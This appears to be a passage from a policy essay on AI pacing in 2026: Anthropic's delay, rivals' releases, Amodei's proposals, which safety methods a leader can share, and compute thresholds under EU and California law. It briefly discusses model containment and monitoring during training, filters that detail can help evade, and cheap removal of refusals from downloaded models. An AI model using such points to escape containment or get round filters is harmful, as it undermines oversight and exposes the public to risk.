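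No incident prompted Anthropic to announce its November delay. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted more time to protect the next model's weights and improve its alignment. It also moved more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) says that Anthropic limited its employees' use of one new model while it strengthened its monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, a count that reflects effort but not how serious the issues were.

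Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot check the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic decides when the work is finished. The blog still believes there was some delay, because in its stock-market prospectus Anthropic had already told investors about one of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this far too short. If six more generations of models come between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability, as he supposes, the 14-day wait would add at most 12 weeks in total. The 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require would add 12 to 18 months.

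The six-week delay is also small compared with Anthropic's recent speedup. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company that stopped all work for six weeks of the year would still make about 1.8 times the previous year's progress.

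### What rivals did in the meantime

Other developers kept releasing models, and so did the two companies that had paused. Mills (2026) reports in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that Google presented Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), counts 12 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists two from Anthropic on 9 November, one from Alibaba on 16 November, and GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI on 17 November. OpenAI released this newer Astra about seven weeks after the news that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

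These releases show that no pause held up new systems for long. They aren't evidence that anyone sped up to exploit a rival's pause, because developers had probably begun work on the models well before it. In the example's terms, one or two of the five developers took more care with some of their work, and all five continued to deploy.

It is hard to tell how far the pauses set the companies back. OpenAI writes in *People must remain in control of the future* that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos from February to June. Both companies have reasons to emphasise their sacrifices. Investors did not seem worried by the November delay.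 Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, although part of the rise may have come from index funds that had to buy the stock.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research when necessary. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

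Amodei's essay of that day proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with governments' help where competition law would prevent this.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

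Anthropic committed only to giving the evaluators access, and OpenAI matched this commitment. Rivals have been more willing to copy a measure that barely slows them down than a pause. Even this measure may be weaker than it sounds. The blogger thezvi finds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

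Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that one company's good practices spread because job candidates and customers reward them, and that they spread most effectively when the company is in the lead. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. thezvi objects that a company leading in both capabilities and good practices pushes its rivals to move faster as well as more safely, and that it could set an example from second place.

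### Which safety methods a leader can share

The leader lowers its followers' risk most directly by giving them its methods. The safest methods to share make a system less dangerous without making it more capable. For example, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company isolates models during training. The training environments have no internet connection and several layers of defence, and OpenAI has its strongest models attack them as a test. A follower that copies this design improves its containment without making its model more capable.

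| Method | Does it make a follower's model more capable? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Containment and monitoring | hardly | the follower has to pay for it |
| Security for weights | no | no use to a follower that publishes its weights |
| Reports of flaws and incidents | hardly | attackers may use a flaw before others repair it |
| Filters for dangerous requests | hardly | details help people evade them, and users of downloaded models can leave them out |
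| Training models to do what people want | often | it also makes the model more useful and valuable |

OpenAI handled the difficulty with reports sensibly when its agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. The source code had included a fix for the root cause for months, but no release contained it. OpenAI told the maintainers, who published updated versions.

The last row of the table includes some of the most important safety research. Researchers developed training with human feedback partly to make AI follow people's intentions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A follower that received such a method could build a useful product with far less compute,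 so it might deploy sooner.

Sharing a safety method can lead more developers to deploy, even if the method adds no capability, because safer technology encourages bolder use. Suppose the leader has used such a method to halve its risk to 5%, two followers deploy at 10%, and two others hold back because they consider 10% too dangerous. The total risk is about 23%. If the leader shares the method and all four followers then deploy at 5%, the total risk is still about 23%. If three of the four followers had been holding back, sharing would raise the total from about 15% to 23%.

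The leader should consider what its followers would do without its help. If a follower will deploy anyway, adopting the leader's containment and monitoring methods can only make it safer, provided it doesn't then take bigger risks. Most companies now selling or publishing models would deploy anyway, which favours sharing these methods with them. The case for sharing is weaker with a government that is holding back a weapon because it doesn't trust the weapon.

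### Rules that bind only the leader

A law can extend one developer's restraint to others, but only to those it covers. If a law made only the leader halve its risk, the total in the example would still be 38%. If it also slowed the leader down, the followers would catch up sooner, and one of them might take the lead without having to obey the law.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies. He wants it mandatory because a single company that ignored voluntary standards could endanger the public. The same argument applies to a company just below the law's threshold, once its models are dangerous enough. For followers in China, he relies on controls over chip exports and remote access to data centres. These would delay the followers but not make their systems safer.

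Whether existing laws cover a developer depends mostly on how much computation it used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it is equally capable. Providers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The law applies to foreign companies that offer models in the EU, and open weights don't exempt a model above the threshold. But the Act excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes, so it would not cover an army that deployed a stolen model.

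California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents. Only those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law does not set a maximum level for these risks.

Developers behind the leader can build capable models while staying below both the EU's and California's compute thresholds. DeepSeek's R1 came close to OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek trained its base model, V3, with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text). At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

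As training becomes more efficient, more followers will be able to match the leader while staying below the compute thresholds in regulation. If a leader trains a model with 10²⁷ operations today and efficiency triples every year, a follower could match it below California's threshold in about two years and below the EU's in about four. If efficiency instead grows sixfold every year, this would take 1.3 and 2.6 years. People who modify a downloaded model are even harder to regulate. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat them as providers with duties of their own only if they use more than a third of the original training compute, and removing a model's refusals takes far less.

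Lower compute thresholds would cover more followers, but also many harmless models. Amodei and OpenAI prefer thresholds based on what a model can do. OpenAI suggests measuring this partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A capability threshold would still apply to a follower that reached the same capabilities with a tenth of the compute. But to enforce it, regulators would have to test models from many more developers, including some that don't want to sell in their markets.
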